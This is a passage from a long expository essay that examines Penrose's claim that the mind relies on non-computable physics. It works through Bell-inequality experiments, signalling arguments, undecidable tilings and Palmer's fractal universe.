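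That interpretation is doubtful, since Chaitin and Schwartz's theorem associates incompressible strings with fewer failures. The two pseudo-random sources work in unrelated ways but gave nearly the same number of failures, which suggests that both were close to an ideal coin and the quantum device was not. By the team's definition, a failure for the number 9 requires thirteen consecutive groups of three bits, all either 000 or 111. A source that produced one symbol 57 per cent of the time would produce such a sequence about twice as often as a fair one. Such a bias is plausible because the device misread its three states between 5 and 22 per cent of the time, though it probably would not explain a similar excess of failures for 15.

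In 2026 Agüero Trejo and colleagues proposed testing the device instead of the bits. A photon would pass through the generator's circuit and then through a second circuit that reverses every step. If the photon returned to its initial state, the first circuit would be performing the operation that the theory requires. This result would support their applying the theorem to the device, but the proof that the output is non-computable would still depend on the five assumptions.

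## Bell-inequality experiments: what they rule out and what they leave open

The bits from a single quantum generator do not show how nature produced them, but experimenters can learn more from two devices that share entangled particles. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that a large class of explanations for the devices' results imply a numerical limit, and since 1972 experimenters have measured results beyond it. The proof does not depend on what happens inside the devices, so it applies even to undiscovered laws, including non-computable ones.

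### Where the limit of 2 comes from

The most widely used version is the CHSH inequality, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A source sends one particle of each entangled pair to an experimenter, Alice, and the other to a distant experimenter, Bob. Alice chooses between two measurements, a and a′, and Bob chooses between b and b′. Each result is +1 or −1. For each combination of measurements, they multiply the two results from each pair and average the products. This average, E(a, b), is 1 if the results always agree, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they are unrelated.

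A local explanation of the results makes three assumptions:

- Each pair carries some information, λ, that fixes how each particle will respond to either measurement.
- Alice's result depends on λ and on her own setting, but not on Bob's setting, and the same holds for Bob.
- The experimenters' choices of setting have no connection with λ.

Every pair then has four fixed values, A, A′, B and B′, each +1 or −1. Combine them as follows:

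AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The total for each pair is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between those values:

−2 ≤ S ≤ 2, where S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

The third assumption matters because Alice and Bob can each make only one measurement on a pair. The four averages come from different batches of pairs, and each batch has to be a fair sample.

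Local randomness does not raise the limit. If λ fixes only the probability of each result, A, A′, B and B′ become averages between −1 and 1, and the combination still cannot exceed 2. The derivation also does not assume that a program could compute the results from λ, so S could not exceed 2 even if λ contained the answer to every case of the halting problem.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. Suppose two electrons are in a state with equal weights for "both up" and "both down". If Alice and Bob measure spin along directions in a suitable plane, E is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose Alice uses 0° and 90°, and Bob uses 45° and −45°. Three of the four combinations have an angle of 45° and a cosine of 0.707. The fourth has an angle of 135° and a cosine of −0.707, which is subtracted in S. S is therefore 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, about 2.83. Boris Tsirelson proved in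 1980 that no quantum state can give a larger value.

Islam and Wehner (2012), in *Computability limits non-local correlations*, present the inequality in a form that amounts to a game. Two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers agree, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. Players who rely only on a plan made in advance can win at most 75 per cent of the time, while players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent. These figures correspond to S = 2 and S = 2√2.

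### The tests of 2015

Early experiments exceeded the limit but left loopholes. *Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment* (Hardy, 2017) recounts that in 1982 Alain Aspect's team was the first to change the settings while the particles were in flight. But the team switched them periodically, and by bad luck each setting returned to its original value in the time a signal took to cross the apparatus. In 1998 a team in Innsbruck used random number generators 400 metres apart, but the detectors still missed many photons, and the ones they caught might not have been typical.

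Three teams closed both gaps in 2015. The p-value in the table is the probability that a local explanation would produce data at least as far beyond the limit:

| Place | Entangled objects | Distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | electron spins in two diamonds | 1.3 kilometres | 0.04 |
| Vienna | photons | 58 metres | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, Colorado | photons | 184 metres | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the Delft experiment, by Bas Hensen and colleagues, each diamond sent a photon to a station between the laboratories. About once an hour, detectors there registered a combination showing that the two electrons were entangled, and the team counted that trial whatever happened next. After 245 trials, S was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The photon teams used a related inequality that allows for missed particles, and they collected far more data.

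Later tests removed the remaining statistical doubt. In 2023 a team in Zurich entangled two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart and measured S = 2.075 over more than a million trials. The excess over 2 was small, but it was more than twenty times the uncertainty.

### Certified randomness

Engineers have turned these violations into a source of random numbers that users can check without trusting the manufacturer. A factory could fill an ordinary generator with bits from a secret list, and its customers might never notice. Two separated boxes that followed such lists could not exceed S = 2. In 2010 Stefano Pironio and colleagues calculated how well anyone could predict one of the results, assuming that quantum mechanics is correct and that the boxes cannot communicate:

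highest chance of a correct guess = ½ + ½√(2 − S²/4)

At S = 2, the maximum probability of correctly guessing a measurement result is 1, so the results may be completely predictable. The maximum falls to about 0.87 at the Delft value of 2.42, and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at 2√2.

Pironio's team took around a month to extract 42 certified bits from about 3,000 pairs of trapped ions. In 2018 a group in Boulder used photons to produce 1,024 bits from ten minutes of data. In 2025 Gautam Kavuri and colleagues opened a public service based on the same kind of experiment. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 bits after each success.

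The certificate means only that nobody could have known the bits beforehand. They would still pass the test if a law determined every one of them, as long as nobody could use that law to predict them.

### Nothing local to read

Some early critics of Penrose thought quantum randomness and non-locality were both irrelevant. In a commentary on Penrose's 1990 summary, Alexis Manaster-Ramer, Walter Savitch and Wlodek Zadrozny noted that quantum chance can at most make computation more efficient. The linguist Thomas Roeper asked whether "the tyranny of raw chance" was any closer to how the mind works. Chalmers wrote that physical processes may well be non-local, but that algorithms "were never committed to locality in the first place". A program can easily calculate the results at two distant places together, as the cosine rule for E illustrates.

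Bell's theorem sharpens this kind of criticism. A mind can learn something from a collapse only if the outcome carries information. The Bell experiments show that no information entangled particles carry with them can account for the results, unless one of the theorem's other assumptions fails. For such particles, this excludes the possibility that some undiscovered property of the microtubule stores the answer to a mathematical question and the collapse reveals it. A critic can conclude that there is no local information in a collapse for a mind to use.

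This is a good argument against stored answers, but Penrose does not propose them. He thinks the choice occurs in the collapse itself. The inequality also concerns pairs of systems, and Bell showed that it is easy to construct a model of a single spin in which hidden information fixes every result. (The Kochen–Specker theorem restricts such models for systems with three or more states.) The experiments therefore do not directly exclude a hidden local cause for the collapse of an isolated superposition, although it would be odd if single systems and pairs obeyed different laws.

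### Determinism without locality

The experiments also allow laws that determine every outcome, provided those laws are non-local. The best-known example is the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, which Allori and Bricmont (2025) defend in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*. In this theory every particle always has a definite position. The quantum state acts as a wave that guides the particles, and it never collapses. When a magnet separates spin up from spin down, the particle's starting position within the wave determines which way it goes.

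When two particles are entangled, the velocity of each depends on the position of the other at the same moment, however far apart they are. Alice's choice of measurement can therefore change what Bob's particle does, and S can reach 2√2 even though the laws are deterministic.

In Bohm's theory, each outcome is fixed in advance, partly by the particles' exact positions, which nobody can know. Allori and Bricmont explain that if these positions initially follow the Born rule's probabilities, they continue to do so. Any instrument that might locate the particles more precisely is itself made of particles that follow the same rule. A brain would face this limit too. The guiding laws also appear to be as computable as the Schrödinger equation, so anything non-computable in the outcomes would come from the starting positions, which need not encode any mathematics.

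Penrose accepts that nature is non-local, and in *Towards an Objective Physics of Bell Non-Locality* he argues that this non-locality "must be gravitationally related". His reason is that it appears only when a quantum state collapses. While two entangled particles evolve smoothly, neither has a definite result that could match the other's. The match appears when one of them collapses, and Penrose attributes collapse to gravity. He looks for a suitable description in twistor theory, his reformulation of spacetime in which light rays are more basic than points.

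The inference depends on the claim that collapse is a real event. Bohm's theory has non-local influences without collapse, so non-locality alone is not evidence that gravity is involved. As Chalmers noted, it is not evidence of non-computability either. Accepting non-locality protects Penrose from the simplest use of Bell's theorem, but it exposes him to a different problem.

### A biased collapse would send messages

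Alice and Bob cannot use entangled particles to communicate. Under this no-signalling principle, as Islam and Wehner state it, the probability of each of Alice's results, given her setting, is the same whatever setting Bob chooses. Bob's choice affects only how their results match, which they can discover only by comparing them.

The Born rule prevents signalling through entanglement, but a brain that altered the Born probabilities could make it possible. Suppose a microtubule in Alice's brain shares many entangled pairs with Bob's laboratory, each with equal weights for "both up" and "both down". Normally she and Bob would each get "up" half the time. If her brain could raise her share of "up" results to 60 per cent, Bob's would rise to 60 per cent too, because the two results always agree.

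With 400 pairs, Bob expects about 200 "up" results if Alice's brain does nothing and about 240 if it applies the bias. Chance typically moves either count by about 10. If he treats a count above 220 as a message, he will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

At 40 collapses a second, the 400 pairs take ten seconds, so the message would travel faster than light if Bob were more than 3 million kilometres away. If all 400 collapsed together in 25 milliseconds, any distance over 7,500 kilometres would be enough. According to relativity, some moving observers would see such a message arrive before Alice sent it, and a suitable exchange of messages could let her send one into her own past.

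Alice could send a signal without consciously controlling the bias, as long as the outcome depends on the mathematical question her brain is considering. She could send "yes" by thinking about a program that she knows will halt, and "no" by thinking about one that she knows will not. Even a bias of 51 per cent towards the right answer would be enough, because Bob could learn from the frequencies in his halves of the pairs whatever her brain could learn from hers. Each would need about 13,500 pairs.

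A defender of Penrose could reply that the shielded tubulins of Orch OR are not entangled with anything far away, so there is no distant partner to receive a message. This may be true of every brain that has ever existed. As a principle, though, it requires the law to ignore the question whenever a partner exists. Suppose that a superposition with equal weights gives 60 per cent "up" if it is unentangled and 50 per cent if it is entangled. Bob can then send messages to Alice by choosing how to measure his particles first:

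| Bob's measurement | State it leaves in Alice's brain | Share of "up" in Alice's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down | definitely up or definitely down, equally often | 50 per cent |
| Along a direction at right angles | an unentangled superposition with equal weights | 60 per cent |

Penrose could appeal to his claim that entangled surroundings mask the non-computable influence, but that claim depends on the mass displaced in those surroundings. If Bob's partner were a single photon, it would add practically nothing to the gravitational self-energy, and the masking would have no obvious reason to occur.

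Another reply is that the results carry information in their order, while their long-run frequencies stay normal. This avoids signalling if the order is fixed regardless of what the brain does, for example if successive collapses followed the digits of Ω. Alice and Bob would then share this list, but neither could change it to send a message. The brain also could not choose which question to ask. If the outcomes instead depend on the question, Alice can send Bob a message by choosing questions with known answers, which changes his frequencies.

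Islam and Wehner describe a pair of boxes that encodes the answer to a question in the relation between two bits. The boxes share a fair random bit, r. One outputs r, and the other outputs r if the answer is "no" and the opposite bit if it is "yes". Each output is random on its own, but anyone who compares the two learns the answer, even if the question is whether a program halts. Two groups of tubulins might do the same inside one brain. Neither group's output frequencies would change, so a distant partner of either group would receive no information.

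No-signalling alone therefore does not rule out a usable non-computable process. Islam and Wehner conclude that either such correlations do not exist or a universal computer cannot simulate every physical process, and Penrose would accept the second alternative. But the law would still have to depart from the Born rule's prediction for the two groups together. If Bob held partners of both groups, he could compare them and read the answer, and the signalling problem would return.

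Antony Valentini has found a similar problem in Bohm's theory. If particle positions did not follow the Born rule, the theory's hidden influences could be used to send messages. In both cases, exact quantum statistics prevent non-locality from being used this way.

### If the mechanism were a program

The result that seems most favourable to Penrose comes from *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016). The paper shows that if a deterministic program chose the results in a Bell experiment, Alice could use it to send messages to Bob, even if neither of them knew the program at the start, as long as they knew a limit on its running time.

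Let Alice's setting in round *n* be *x* and Bob's be *y*, each 0 or 1. A function B(*x*, *y*, *n*) gives Bob's result. Since the results violate the inequality, either Bob's results must depend on Alice's setting in infinitely many rounds or hers must depend on his. Suppose Bob's results depend on Alice's setting. If he knew the function, he could find a setting in those rounds for which his result revealed *x*. For example, the rule might be that in every third round he gets 1 exactly when both settings are 1. He would choose setting 1 in those rounds, and each result would equal *x*.

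Bob can learn the function from examples:

1. He makes a numbered list of all programs that run within the time limit.
2. In some rounds, he and Alice use settings they agreed on in advance. He records his results and adopts the first program on the list that matches them all.
3. In the other rounds, Alice enters a bit of her message. Bob uses his current program to choose a setting that should reveal it.
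4. Whenever a learning round contradicts his program, he moves to the next one that fits all the data.

The correct program is on the list, so Bob can make only finitely many wrong choices before he settles on one that always fits the learning rounds. But that program might fit only those rounds. If the odd rounds were for learning and the even rounds for messages, it could be right in every odd round and wrong in every even one.

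Alice and Bob prevent this by mixing the two kinds of round in a schedule that no program within the time limit can exploit. Bendersky and colleagues define such a schedule with a betting game, in which a gambler sees the schedule one entry at a time and bets on the next. The schedule is good enough if no betting strategy that runs within the time limit can win an unlimited amount. If Bob's final program were wrong infinitely often, but never in a learning round, a gambler could calculate where it was wrong and safely bet that those would be message rounds. By the same reasoning, Bob's result depends on Alice's bit in infinitely many message rounds.

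A computer can produce such a schedule if it runs for somewhat longer than the time limit, so Alice and Bob can calculate it beforehand and don't need random bits. If the protocol needed truly random bits, we would have to assume something non-computable in order to test whether the world is computable.

Bob never knows when he has finished learning and cannot calculate in advance how long it will take, but the number of rounds is finite. If he needed a million rounds of a microsecond each, the message would reach him faster than light could over any distance greater than 300,000 kilometres.

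The time limit is essential, because no learner can succeed for all computable functions. Bendersky and colleagues defend it by citing a physical bound on computing speed, 2*mc*²/πħ steps a second for a system of mass *m*. For one kilogram this is about 5 × 10⁵⁰. But the bound applies to computers made of matter, and a law of nature need not be carried out by such a computer. The protocol therefore does not rule out a deterministic program with no known limit on its running time.

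### Why this need not help a mind

A result by Bendersky and colleagues fits Penrose's hopes. If the results of Bell experiments are deterministic and nobody can use them to send messages (no-signalling), then no program with a known time limit can be producing them. A deterministic, non-computable law would meet this requirement.

Pure chance would also fit the experiments, because the theorem of Bendersky and colleagues applies only if the results are determined. They conclude that there must be truly unpredictable physical processes. They also see no conflict with Bohm's theory, in which the laws are deterministic but the starting positions are randomly distributed and unknowable.

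Even a deterministic mechanism could satisfy the theorem without answering any questions. For example, an endless list of coin tosses could have been made at the Big Bang, and the next entries, together with Alice's and Bob's settings, could fix each pair of results. Every result would be determined, yet Bob's program could never learn to predict the list. A brain with access to this non-computable list would have only a record of old coin tosses.

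The theorem creates a difficulty for a mechanism that a brain could use. Suppose that collapses gave people access to a halting oracle, and that a program with the same oracle chose the results of Bell experiments. Bob could then repeat the protocol with a list of programs that consult the oracle. The proof seems to work as before, so Alice could send him messages. To keep the influence hidden, the mechanism would have to be non-computable even for someone with the oracle, and more generally for someone with any non-computable resource that people can exploit.

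*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (Wolf, 2017) reaches a related result without assuming determinism, using compressibility in place of probability. The argument assumes that Alice's and Bob's settings form strings that no program can shorten, and that her results give no information about his settings beyond what her own settings give. Then, for idealised boxes that always win the game described above, any program that prints Alice's results must be at least about a quarter as long as the results, so they are non-computable. Wolf extends the conclusion to correlations that real laboratories can produce, using a version of the inequality with many settings.

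An earlier paper, Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Causality*, explains the advantage of the argument from compressibility, which uses only the settings and results that actually occurred. Bell's argument compares the results of measurements that nobody can carry out together, such as a and a′ on the same particle.

Wolf concludes that either no device in nature can produce a non-computable sequence or "even a single photon can do it". This supports Penrose only awkwardly, because it makes non-computable output plausible but implies that ordinary photons in a laboratory could produce it without a brain or a special arrangement of tubulins. The photons also produce it only if the experimenters supply non-computable settings, and nothing in the proof implies that the results answer a mathematical question.

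### Letting people choose the settings

All these arguments assume that the measurement settings have no connection with whatever determines the results. The physicist Tim Palmer rejects that assumption. Experimenters have tried to make such a connection as unlikely as possible by choosing the settings with quantum random number generators and with light from distant stars. Hardy proposes letting people choose them.

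Hardy starts from the possibility that the physical world is local and deterministic. A random number generator would then follow fixed laws, and information about its earlier state could reach the other laboratory at the speed of light. The particles there could respond to the setting the generator was going to produce, and S could exceed 2 without any faster influence. But if human minds are outside physics and can change what happens in the brain, the earlier state of the world would contain no information about their choices. If people switched the settings at the last moment, S should fall to 2 or below, and quantum mechanics would be wrong.

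The difficulty is that light crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, far less time than anyone needs to press a button. Hardy therefore suggests placing about 100 people at each end with electrodes on their scalps and letting their brain signals switch the settings directly. If each person produced ten switches a second and the experiment used the layout of an earlier one in the Canary Islands, about one pair in a hundred would have a fresh human choice at both ends. Sixteen hours of data would give a result sixteen standard deviations from the limit, and two hours would give about six.

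Hardy considers a failure of quantum mechanics very unlikely but thinks one would reveal something special about humans. He suggests using the experiment as a new Turing test, in which pairs of people and pairs of machines try to bring S down to 2 by controlling the switches.

The Big Bell Test, a simpler experiment with human choices, took place on 30 November 2016. About 100,000 volunteers produced more than 97 million bits, mostly by playing an online game. Laboratories on five continents used the bits to choose the measurement settings in thirteen experiments with photons, atoms and superconducting circuits. The results, published in 2018, violated the limits on local theories, as quantum mechanics predicts. A team in Munich also compared human bits with bits from a quantum generator and found S to be about 2.4 with either.

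The volunteers' choices did not test Hardy's idea, because they travelled over the internet and were available at both ends before the measurements. A mechanism that responded to settings at the speed of light would have had enough time to affect the results. The experiment is evidence only against the cruder suggestion that human choices change the results regardless of when people make them.

Neither experiment tests Penrose's theory. Hardy's effect requires a local physical world and minds that act on it from outside, while Penrose believes that the world is non-local and that minds are part of it. If his theory is correct, people's choices might be non-computable, but S should still be above 2.

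## Attempts to describe a law that is neither random nor computable

The universe of the clock and the lamp showed that a law can be exact and free of chance without being computable. Penrose makes the same point with his own imaginary universes.

### A universe that runs on tiles

*Bell's Theorem, Non-Computability and Conformal Cyclic Cosmology* (Palmer, 2021) describes a version in which each state of the universe is a pair of finite sets of polyominoes, and a non-computable rule based on tiling the plane determines the next state. The answers to such questions determine how this universe evolves, whereas the lamp only displayed them.

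An earlier version, in *The Emperor's New Mind*, used programs instead of tiles. According to a summary on Physics Forums by a reader called klen, the state is a pair of whole numbers (*m*, *n*). If a certain machine stops when given *m*, the next state is (*m* + 1, *n*). If it never stops, the next state is (*n* + 1, *m*).

The same rule works with a numbered list of polyomino sets. Suppose that set 1 is a single square, set 2 is a ring of eight squares around a hole, and set 4 is a domino, which is two squares side by side. Squares and dominoes tile the plane, but rings do not, because nothing can fill the holes. Starting from (1, 3), the universe develops as follows:

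| State | First set in the pair | Does it tile the plane? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | single square | yes | (2, 3) |
| (2, 3) | ring with a hole | no | (4, 2) |
| (4, 2) | domino | yes | (5, 2) |

If set 5 tiles the plane, the universe moves to (6, 2), and if not, to (3, 5). klen wondered why the next state should be (*m* + 1, *n*). There is no deep reason, since any rule would do if it made the next state depend on a question that no program can answer in every case.

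Infinitely many sets fail to tile, so the two numbers keep swapping, and each moves up the list one step at a time. Every set is therefore eventually tested. A program that could predict the universe's whole history would solve the tiling problem for all of them.

No program can do that, because tiles can simulate a computer. The tiles can be squares with coloured edges, placed so that they touch only where their colours match. The colours along one row can record a Turing machine's tape, the position of its head and its internal state. The matching rule then forces the row above to record the same tape one step later. If the set contains no tile for the machine's stopping state, the rows can continue forever only if the machine never stops.

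The designer also has to ensure that every tiling contains a computation, since endless blank tape would match too. Robert Berger did this in 1966 with more than 20,000 tiles. A program that solved the tiling problem would therefore solve the halting problem. Bumps and notches can replace the colours, which turns the squares into polyominoes.

A computer that tries larger and larger patches will eventually identify any set that cannot tile the plane, and will eventually find the repeating block of any set that can tile it in a repeating pattern. If every set were of one of these kinds, this search would always give an answer. The mathematician Raphael Robinson therefore concluded that some sets must tile the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Penrose found a famous example in the 1970s that uses just two shapes.

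The shapes can be very simple. In *Undecidability of Tiling with a Tromino*, Abel, Demaine and colleagues (2025) start with a repeating arrangement of L-shaped pieces, each made of three squares, and ask whether more copies can fill the gaps. They prove that no program can answer this for every such arrangement, although a program can if the pieces are dominoes.

To help a brain, a non-computable law would have to meet four conditions:

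1. It must define a choice that no program could reproduce.
2. The brain must be able to put a question to it, by arranging matter so that the outcome depends on the question.
3. The brain must be able to read the answer in a limited time and with limited accuracy.
4. The outcomes must agree with the quantum statistics that experiments have tested.

The tiling universe meets the first condition but not the second. It goes through the list of tile sets in a fixed order, so anyone who wanted to know whether a particular set tiles the plane would have to wait until the universe reached that set.

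### A wave with a non-computable height

The best-known candidate from established physics is the wave equation in three dimensions, which describes sound and light. In 1981, Pour-El and Richards showed that a wave can start with a height that a computer can calculate to any accuracy at every point, and later have a height that no computer can calculate.

A wave with the same shape in every direction shows how this can happen. Let *f*(*r*) be its starting height at distance *r* from the centre. If the wave starts at rest and travels at speed 1, its height at the centre after a time *t* is

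*u*(0, *t*) = *f*(*t*) + *t* *f*′(*t*)

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The slope appears because the wave comes to a focus at the centre, which turns steepness into height. At time 1 the height is *f*(1) + *f*′(1), so it is non-computable if *f* is computable but its slope at 1 is not.

One can construct such an *f* by running all programs together, one step at a time. If program *n* stops at step *k* of the whole run, *f* gets a ripple with slope 2⁻ⁿ at *r* = 1 and height at most 2⁻ᵏ. A computer can calculate *f* to any accuracy, because ripples from late steps are too low to matter. But these ripples can still be steep. If program 3 stops after a billion steps, its ripple adds 1/8 to the slope at *r* = 1. The binary digits of the total slope show which programs stop, and they can be determined from the height of the wave at the centre at time 1.

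This meets the first condition in theory, but nobody could build the wave. The ripple for a program that stops at step 1,000 would be at most 10⁻³⁰¹ units high, and matter made of atoms cannot have detail that fine. A wave with only the ripples from the first thousand steps would show only which programs had stopped by then, which the engineer would already know from calculating the ripples.

The result also depends on what information the computer receives. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that a computer can calculate the later wave if it can calculate the starting slope as well as the starting height. This fits Penrose's objection that the effect needs data that are not smooth. In *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (2018), Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak regard it as an open question whether suitable starting data can occur in nature.

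Penrose has other reasons for looking beyond continuous mathematics for a non-computable law. In his 2012 foreword, he notes that mathematicians have several competing definitions of computability for real numbers, and that every measurement has some error. In a University of Oxford podcast interview that year, he said that step-by-step simulations can probably approximate continuous equations closely enough.

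Besides collapse, Penrose has considered a gap in classical physics that Paul Dirac pointed out in 1938, and he proposes exploring it in *Non-computability in Physics*. Dirac's equation from that year describes a charged particle that loses energy by radiating. The particle speeds up without limit unless its starting acceleration is exactly right, and the right value depends on forces that will act on it later. An extra law might fit there, but the equation gives no reason to expect a non-computable one.

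### Black holes and infinite materials

General relativity may allow a machine that meets the second and third conditions. Copeland and colleagues describe a pair of computers in a spacetime where the first computer's endless future lies entirely within the second's past. A user asks the second computer whether a program stops. It writes 0, for "never stops", and passes the question to the first computer, which runs the program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the second computer receives a signal, it changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour on the second computer's clock, the first computer has had unlimited time to run the program, so the digit showing is correct.

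István Németi and colleagues argue that a huge, slowly rotating black hole could provide such a spacetime, but other physicists and philosophers think the scheme faces serious physical problems. Even if it works, it does not involve collapse of the quantum state and is far too large to fit inside a brain.

Another example comes from ordinary quantum mechanics. Some materials have a gap between their lowest possible energy and the next one up, while in others the energies are continuous. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can correctly determine, for every description of how neighbouring atoms interact, whether the material has a gap. Copeland and colleagues suggest that a non-computable brain might therefore be possible without any new physics.

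That seems too hopeful. The theorem is about infinite sheets of atoms, and a computer can calculate the energies of any finite sheet. But it cannot, in general, calculate how large a sheet must be before its behaviour changes. Someone could test larger and larger samples, but no sample would show that the change would never come. Running a program for longer and longer has the same limitation.

### Crystals that seem to plan ahead

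In 1982 Dan Shechtman discovered an alloy whose atoms form an orderly pattern with a symmetry that no repeating crystal can have. The patterns of such quasicrystals resemble Penrose's non-repeating tilings. These tilings are hard to assemble, because a tile that fits its neighbours can make it impossible to continue the tiling much further away.

Penrose doubted that a quasicrystal could form correctly if atoms were added one at a time. In 1990 he suggested that many arrangements grow together in superposition until one becomes real, and that connections between neurons might grow or shrink in a similar way. Prospect reports that at his 2013 talk he wondered whether entanglement makes atoms in one place respond to what is happening in another.

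Physicists have found more ordinary explanations for how quasicrystals grow. In 1988 George Onoda, Paul Steinhardt and colleagues published rules for growing a Penrose tiling by looking only at the tiles around each corner. The rules add a tile wherever only one choice is possible, and growth can continue indefinitely only from a special seed. Real crystals also don't have to form perfectly the first time. In 2015 a Japanese team watched a quasicrystal grow under an electron microscope and saw misplaced clusters form at the edge and then rearrange themselves.

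But the explanation of growth matters less to Penrose's case than it may seem, because he concedes that the tilings relevant to quasicrystals are algorithmic, even though the general tiling problem is not. A short program can print a Penrose tiling of any size by repeatedly dividing large tiles into smaller ones. Even if atoms did use superposition to find the pattern, a computer could find it too.

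### Palmer's fractal universe

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist whose doctoral thesis Penrose examined, has tried to describe the laws of nature in a way that makes them non-computable. He starts with systems that settle down. In one example, a point circles a centre while its distance *r* from the centre changes at the rate *r*(1 − *r*). The distance grows if it is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1, so the point gets ever closer to the circle *r* = 1. A point already on that circle has always been there and will never leave. Palmer calls a set with this property an invariant set.

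The invariant set of a chaotic system can be a fractal, with gaps at every scale and no volume. Palmer supposes that the universe is on such a set, and that the shape of the set is the basic law of physics. A state in one of the gaps would then be physically impossible, however similar to a possible one.

Palmer adapts several of Penrose's ideas. One is a thought experiment about a galaxy-sized box with mirrored walls, in which black holes form and evaporate over immense periods. In Penrose's account, black holes destroy information, which makes different histories of the box converge, while quantum collapse makes histories diverge. Penrose thinks the two effects balance. Palmer supposes that convergence is stronger, which would shrink the range of possible states towards a fractal. Penrose's theory that the universe passes through an endless series of eras, each with its own Big Bang, would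 give the universe time to settle onto that fractal. Palmer also treats collapse as gravitational, and has neighbouring histories gather into clusters that correspond to the possible results.

Penrose and Palmer respond differently to Bell's theorem. Penrose expects the new theory to have non-locality built in, but Palmer wants to keep physics both local and deterministic. To do this, he gives up statistical independence, the assumption that measurement settings have no connection with whatever determines the results.

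Suppose Alice and Bob measure a pair of particles with settings a and b. In Palmer's theory, worlds in which they measured the same pair with a′ and b, or with a and b′, lie in gaps. The proof that S cannot exceed 2 needs values for all these cases, so it no longer applies.

The gaps arise because Palmer allows only quantum states whose probabilities and angles are fractions with a fixed, very large denominator *p*. Ivan Niven proved that if an angle is a fraction of a full turn, its cosine is a fraction only when it is 0, ±½ or ±1. For example, adding two waves of size 1 that are an eighth of a turn apart gives a wave whose squared size is 2 + √2. That is not a fraction, so the sum is not an allowed state.

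Theories that give up statistical independence have a poor reputation because they seem to need a conspiracy. Bell imagined choosing the measurement settings according to whether the millionth digit of some number was odd or even, and found it hard to believe that such a digit could have anything to do with the particles. Palmer replies that if the digit were different and the particles the same, the world would be in a gap. He adds that experimenters can still choose settings however they like, and that the particles measured with one pair of settings are statistically like those measured with any other.

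Critics also object that the theory is fine-tuned, since a tiny change would turn a possible world into an impossible one. Palmer answers with a different measure of distance, based on the levels of the fractal, by which no impossible state is close to a possible one. This removes the fine-tuning only if his measure, rather than the ordinary one, is physically correct, and he assumes that it is. In 2022 the physicist Indrajit Sen built an explicit model from Palmer's proposal and found that the model was non-local after all.

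In a version published in 2024, Palmer distinguishes the setting an experimenter selects on a dial from the exact setting, which differs slightly from one pair of particles to the next. This distinction makes it easier to see how the choice on the dial could be free, but the exact settings are still connected with the particles.

The non-computability is also weaker than Penrose needs. Palmer relies on a theorem by Lenore Blum and colleagues, who studied imaginary machines that handle infinitely precise numbers. No such machine can decide whether a point belongs to a fractal. Penrose had asked this about the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, and reported in 1990 that Blum had told him the answer. But by the same definition, no machine can decide which points lie above the curve *y* = *e*ˣ, even though any graphics program can draw that curve. Simant Dube showed that questions about certain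 specially designed fractals are as hard as standard non-computable problems, but Palmer has not shown that the universe's fractal is one of these fractals.

A brain in Palmer's universe could not use the fractal as an oracle, because everything that happens is on the set and the brain would never get the answer "not on the set". Palmer accepts that nobody can work out beforehand which states are possible. The theory agrees with quantum mechanics for small numbers of entangled particles but predicts different results when the number becomes comparable with *p*, so experimenters could in principle test it.

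### Checking the candidates

The table compares these proposals with Penrose's own:

| Proposal | Non-computable choice? | Can a brain ask? | Can it read the answer? | Fits quantum statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling universe | yes | no | yes, in a fixed order | has none |
| Wave equation | on paper | no | no, needs unlimited accuracy | classical theory |
| Black-hole computer | yes, if it can exist | no, but a user could | no, but a user could | no known conflict |
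| Energy gap | only for infinite materials | no known way | no | yes |
| Quasicrystals | no | no | no | yes |
| Palmer's fractal | in a weak sense | no | no | yes, for few particles |
| Penrose's collapse | assumed, not defined | through signals to microtubules | through the firing of neurons | only if the question does not change the odds |

Only Penrose's proposal includes a way for a brain to influence the quantum process and be influenced by its outcome. However, he has not written down a rule that determines which alternative occurs (first column). His proposal could also allow signals faster than light, because the outcomes depend on the question the brain is trying to answer (last column).

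Filling in the first column would bring back the problem that Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem seems to rule out any exactly specified device, computable or not. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose suggested that the physical law might be more powerful than a computer but less powerful than a halting oracle. Copeland and colleagues accept that this suggestion is coherent, because logicians have known since the 1950s that problems of intermediate difficulty exist. But they point out that Penrose's argument works just as well against a machine with an intermediate oracle.

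Copeland and colleagues recommend separating the two claims. Whether the brain does something non-computable is a question for experiment, and they know of no evidence that it does. Dropping the Gödel argument would remove the difficulty, along with Penrose's main reason for expecting such a law.

### Would an oracle feel anything?

A laptop with a halting oracle could immediately settle Goldbach's conjecture, but it is hard to see why the oracle would make the laptop conscious. Aaronson asks why being a computer with an oracle should feel like something if being an ordinary computer does not.

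Searle thinks that a computer could simulate a brain without having a mind. Penrose called this view tenable but unhelpful, because it does not explain why brains produce mental qualities and computers running the same algorithms do not. His own theory raises a similar question about why non-computable processes would produce those qualities. In a commentary on the 1990 summary, Franklin Boyle wrote that Penrose restates the mind–body problem without bringing anyone closer to solving it.

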